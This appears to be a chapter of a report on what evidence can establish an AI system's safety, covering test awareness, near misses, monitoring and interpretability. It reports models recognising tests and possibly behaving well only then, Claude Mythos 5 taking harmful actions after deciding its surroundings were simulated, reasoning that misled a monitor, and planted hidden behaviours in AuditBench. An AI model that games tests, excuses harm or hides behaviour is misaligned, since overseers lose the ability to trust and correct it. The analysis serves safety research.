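Current models can often recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own behaviour came from tests or from real use. It identified at least 98.9% of the records from every kind of traditional test, and wrongly classed 5.38% of real conversations as tests. It classified replayed conversations much more like real ones, so testing a model on them is rather like observing it in real use.

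Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. GPT-5.2 was tested on whether it would misbehave. In 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the type of test, it wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a newer model, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, considered that it might be in such a test.

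An example shows how much this could weaken the evidence. Suppose a safe model never misbehaves, while a dangerous one behaves well whenever it recognises a test but misbehaves in 10% of other cases. We start out thinking that a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and it then passes 100 tests.

| Share of tests that the model recognises | Chance that a dangerous model passes all 100 | Our belief that the model is dangerous falls from 50% to |
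|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 96% | 67% | 40% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

If the model recognises 96% of the tests, only about four of the 100 are informative. The developer would need about 2,600 tests to get as much evidence as 100 unrecognised tests would provide. If the model recognises every test, running more of them doesn't add any evidence.

This is a worst case. A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would, and UK AISI's figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved better because of its suspicions. Recognizing a test also differs from what Volkswagen did, because its engineers designed the software to cheat.

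A model can also mistake reality for a simulation, as Claude Mythos 5 did in the incidents of 2026. It apparently treated this belief as permission to do things that would be wrong in reality. Anthropic notes that many of its training tasks are simulations, which may have made the model too quick to assume it is in one. A model with this habit might behave worse in tests than in real use, or equally badly in both if it can't tell them apart.

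Bad behaviour in a test is therefore hard to interpret. When Anthropic recreated its incident in a simulation, its newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. The company is cautious about how far the result applies to the real world. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the UK AISI incident in similar recreations. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to count bad behaviour in simulations as important evidence anyway. This seems safer, because a model on the real internet had already excused its actions by saying that its surroundings were simulated.

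A model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor too. When Anthropic ran its existing monitoring program on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the program flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, apparently because the model had written that it was in a simulation. When the researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions and their results, the program flagged about 50%. Developers rely on such reasoning to understand what agents are doing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

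### Learning from near misses

Defenders of monitoring can answer that disasters rarely come without warning. Aviation became safe largely because investigators studied minor failures before they caused crashes. If developers release AI systems in stages and watch them closely, mild failures should reveal most faults while the damage is still small.

The events of 2026 support this to a considerable degree, because Anthropic and UK AISI both improved their safeguards without a catastrophe having to happen first. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find its own incidents within three days. Anthropic has since built monitors that block an agent's actions as they happen, and in its tests these reliably caught the behaviour in question. UK AISI judged that its incident had caused no real-world harm but still paused its riskiest tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous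 capabilities* (2026) describes tighter control of internet access and live monitoring of every test. Most of the work resumed around the start of October, after these changes.

Near misses help only if people notice them first. Let c be the chance that a dangerous event turns into a catastrophe, and d the chance that people notice one that doesn't. If they fix the fault completely as soon as they notice a near miss, the chance that the catastrophe comes first is

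c / [c + (1 − c)d]

| Share of near misses that people notice | If 1 dangerous event in 100 is a catastrophe | If 1 in 2 is a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% |

In the left-hand column, near misses are common, and noticing them makes a very large difference. In the right-hand column, a developer who notices every near miss still faces a 50% chance that the first event is the catastrophe. A more capable model could move a developer from the left-hand column towards the right, because more of its dangerous actions would succeed.

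Delay in detecting dangerous events also adds risk. If ten more happen before anyone reads the log of the first, and each has a 1% chance of becoming a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10%.

The Boeing case shows how people can fail to learn from a near miss. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault on another flight. That crew switched off the motor that was pushing the nose down and landed safely. They reported some of the warnings but not what they had done to regain control, so the next crew took off without knowing. The fatal crash was a much clearer warning to the whole industry, but the aircraft type was still in service when the second crash happened.

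Near misses are also useful only if people can detect them. Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to hide what they had done, which is largely why it could reconstruct the incidents. The company warns that future models may be able to evade its monitors or behave well only when they recognise a test. If so, the most worrying failures would be the least likely to leave near misses on record.

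Staged release limits any harm that grows with the number of users. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, releasing it to 1% of users first means that about 1% as many people receive that advice. Staged release offers less protection against a harm that spreads by itself, such as malicious software that copies itself between computers, because a single early user could be enough to start it.

It also assumes that the developer can go back a stage. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because it ran the model on its own computers. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't recall the copies if a fault turns up later.

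Monitoring protects people by revealing harms that others have already suffered. The 1971 warning about DES came too late for the daughters already exposed, but it protected children conceived later. When a harm is both irreversible and large enough to affect everyone, there is no later group to protect. Anthropic's risk report makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats. For irreversible threats, a developer needs its evidence before the first case. Milder failures can provide some of that evidence if they have the same cause as the catastrophe, but a developer has little basis for claiming a shared cause if it doesn't know how its model produces either.

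## What understanding a model adds

Someone who knew how a model worked could predict some of its failures before they harmed anyone. This would help most with rare harms, late harms and new cases, where a record of outcomes is weakest. But people can be wrong about how a model works, just as surgeons were wrong about mastectomy, so a claim to understand a model needs evidence too. The obvious test is whether the person can predict what the model will do in cases nobody has observed.

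### Four kinds of understanding

Some models, such as the National Early Warning Score, are simple enough to read. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions and stop trying to explain opaque ones.

Many developers try to explain opaque models, usually with a second program that runs after the model. Some of these programs produce a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image, such as an X-ray, that most influenced the output. Others estimate how much each fact about a patient raised or lowered the predicted risk.

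Researchers can also study the mechanism directly. In a neural network, this means studying the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the activations (the numbers the network computes between input and output). This field is called mechanistic interpretability.

People can also know why the process that built a model is reliable while knowing very little about the model itself. Theunissen and Browning call this an "institutional explanation". *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes it as covering the design decisions, the developers' efforts to avoid bias and their work with the doctors who will use the model.

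Knowing how a model was developed can be useful, and this knowledge can be easy to get. With the American health-care algorithm, it was enough to know that the developers had trained it to predict cost. This knowledge is much weaker evidence that a model won't have rare failures, because few developers have completed enough similar projects.

### An X-ray model that could recognise hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. They tested them on new X-rays from both places and on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana.

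A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone. On X-rays from Indiana, its AUC was 0.815.

The combined figure was higher than the figure for either hospital because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays but only 1.2% of NIH's. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would have had an AUC of 0.861.

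The researchers trained another network to identify which hospital each X-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient, but the network could identify the hospital without it. In a sample of NIH images divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

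The researchers then trained pneumonia networks on five sets of 20,000 patients. Each set had equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals, and 5% had pneumonia. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
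| 5% | 5% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.85 | 0.68 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network scored higher on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and tended to do worse on X-rays from elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, but the pattern is convincing.

The pneumonia case is less convincing as an example of looking inside a model successfully. Nobody worked out how the pneumonia network used its roughly seven million parameters, and the heatmaps that picked out the metal token came from a different network, which was trained to name hospitals. The researchers suspected a mechanism and tested it mainly by changing the training data and measuring accuracy. Someone who knew only how the developers had assembled the data could have suspected the same thing.

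Keeping to one hospital would not necessarily avoid the problem. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error in 6,254 images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers realised only after looking through the images that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency images had inverted colours.

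Good results at many hospitals can also hide a shortcut. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, which shows up on later X-rays. Zech and colleagues warn that a network might learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It could then do well at every hospital that treats patients this way, but miss collapsed lungs that doctors haven't treated yet.

### Searching for a hidden behaviour

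Zech and colleagues had a specific suspicion to test, but people who audit a language model may have no idea what is wrong with it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested which tools help in that situation. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model whose weights anyone can download. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

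An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. The researchers repeated each investigation 16 times.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. With this tool, another AI model wrote many varied openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text.

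Tools that read or altered activations helped less. With five of these tools, average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had received the weaker training against confessing. For models that had learned from example conversations, average success stayed at about 34%. One tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, reduced overall success to 22.3%.

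The trouble was partly that the agent often overlooked accurate clues from some tools or couldn't separate them from noise. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools. The study also used planted behaviours, and real faults could be easier or harder to find. Even so, it is a good reason not to assume that access to a model's internals is more useful than well-designed questions.

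*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that has done better. It uses one model trained to describe activations in words and another trained to reconstruct the activations from the description. An accurate reconstruction suggests that the description contained much of the relevant information. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its written output did not mention this.

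That information matters a great deal for judging whether good test results mean anything, and a record of the model's behaviour would not contain it. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee a true description, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

### Estimating a failure too rare to sample

Studying a model's internals could help most with harms that are too rare to observe. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Years of good results before then would not reveal this, but whatever makes the model change its behaviour is already in its weights.

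Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a much simpler version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They chose outputs that small language models produce on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. An output that occurs once in a million inputs has a 94% chance of never appearing in that many runs.

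One approach is to search for inputs that cause the failure, then correct for having searched. Let p(x) be the normal probability of an input x, and q(x) its probability in the search. Then

chance of failure = average of [p(x) / q(x)] × F(x), over inputs drawn from q

where F(x) is 1 if the model fails and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model fails on a fifth of the inputs in some unusual language, and only 1 input in 100,000 is in that language. If researchers draw half their inputs from that language, a tenth of all the runs fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.00002, or 1 in 500,000, which is correct. But the researchers have to find the language first.

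The alternative uses the model's activations and doesn't require finding a single failure. In a simplified case, a failure happens only when two unusual signals appear inside the model together, and each appears in 1 input in 10,000. A sample of 65,536 inputs would contain six or seven with each signal but almost certainly none with both. If the signals are independent, multiplying their rates gives the chance of both, 1 in 100 million. Wu and Hilton's method similarly splits each set of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

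The estimate's weak point is its assumption that the two signals are independent. If one cause produces both, the true rate could be 1 in 10,000, which is 10,000 times the estimate.

Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, but searching for failures did better than using activations. The models had only one to four layers, and each output was a single token (a word or part of a word), whereas the failures people worry about usually involve long sequences of text or actions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adds that, for the rarest outputs, searching often finds no failures and so gives an estimate of zero, while the activation method tends to overestimate rare events.

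Understanding a system can let someone estimate how likely an output is, even when searching can't find an input that produces it. For example, SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any input into a 256-digit binary number. Nobody has a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen number, but someone who knows how the function works can treat its output as random and estimate the chance that a random input produces that number as 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

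More recent work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their study, avoids running the network. In statistics, we can calculate from the shape of a standard bell curve that a number drawn from it will exceed 5 about once in 3.5 million draws, without drawing any numbers. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) do something similar for a whole neural network in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They start with a bell curve for the inputs and calculate from the weights how each layer changes the average, the spread and finer features of the distribution.

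They tested this on networks with four hidden layers, estimating how often an output passed a threshold. Using about as much computation as it takes to run 5,695 ordinary samples, the method was accurate to within 30% for events as rare as about 1 in 570,000. At that rate, 5,695 samples would contain no such event 99% of the time.

*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* is an impressive demonstration that a model's internals can reveal what sampling misses, but so far the method works only for untrained networks with random weights. Training creates structure that the method doesn't track. In the paper, ARC suggests giving the method extra information about that structure and updating it at each training step. ARC also says it is a long way from being able to train the most advanced models with such estimates.

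Even a method that worked on those models would not satisfy every premise. Researchers have to specify which inputs the model might receive, which raises the problem of new cases again. They also need a program that recognises a catastrophe from the model's output. ARC's *Competing with sampling* points out that a model more capable than this program might fool it, in which case the estimate would miss the harm, as a record of outcomes can.

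### When explanations mislead

Hospitals already use explanations of opaque models, so flaws in those explanations are a more immediate concern. Two 2021 papers, one by Ghassemi and colleagues and one by Babic and colleagues, argued that after-the-fact explanations can't do everything they are supposed to do. These explanations only approximate what the model does, and Babic and colleagues called them "fool's gold". Ghassemi and colleagues added that knowing why a model gave an answer doesn't show that the answer is right.

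Hatherley and colleagues review the evidence for these criticisms before replying to them. One study found that explanation programs produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. In other studies, explanations failed to expose misleading patterns a model had learned, or made people more likely to accept its output without thinking. People also reported similar levels of trust whether an explanation was real or empty.

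Supporters of explanations argue that an explanation can be useful without exactly copying the model's reasoning. Human experts also give explanations that don't match how they reached a judgement. In one experiment, radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they had saliency maps. They were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another experiment, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed.

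This seems a good defence of explanations as a tool for doctors. The experiment on predicting outputs is especially relevant, because it tests understanding directly. But the defence doesn't show that explanations can certify a model. Suppose an explanation matches a model for 99.9% of 100,000 patients, so it is wrong about 100 of them. If the model makes a dangerous mistake with 10 patients, all 10 could be among those 100.

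Many explanation programs also learn from the model's past inputs and outputs. They can summarise that record usefully, but it contains no direct evidence about cases unlike those in it.

### Interpretability in late 2026

Understanding a model's mechanisms could avoid these problems, but this is very hard to do for large language models. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break its models down into understandable parts and describe how those parts work together, but a full account has proved difficult. On 3 December, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team had moved towards work likely to improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

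Anthropic now uses methods that read activations to help monitor its models and investigate incidents, but Lindsey's team says these methods are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. So nobody can yet certify a leading language model by examining its internals.

The need for such methods is nonetheless growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only what a model writes may miss more of the important reasoning.

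### How partial understanding and outcomes work together

Even incomplete knowledge of a model can make a record of outcomes much more useful. A hospital group that suspected its X-ray model of recognising hospitals could calculate the AUC for each one, and the fall from 0.931 overall to 0.805 and 0.733 at the individual hospitals would support the suspicion. Without that suspicion, the group would have no particular reason to divide the records by hospital.

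Understanding can also reduce the number of cases needed. Suppose a hospital wants to show that its program for calculating drug doses orders ten times the correct dose less than once in a million patients. By the rule of three, this takes three million patients without an error. Engineers then study the program and conclude that the error can happen only when someone has entered a patient's weight without units, which is true of 1 patient in 20,000. They test 150 such entries and see no error, so the error rate for these entries is below 3/150, or 2%. The overall rate is then below

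0.02 × 1/20,000 = 1 in a million

The engineers' 150 tests can stand in for observing three million patients only if the errors have no other cause. If there is another cause, the tests can't reveal it, and the hospital has only its ordinary record to rely on. If that record covers 30,000 patients without an error, it supports an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the error rate, a hundred times weaker.

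Observing what a model does can also correct a mistaken explanation, as happened when Anthropic reran one of its models' break-ins. Similarly, if the dose program ever orders a tenfold dose for a patient whose weight included units, the engineers have missed a cause, and the hospital should stop relying on the one-in-a-million figure.
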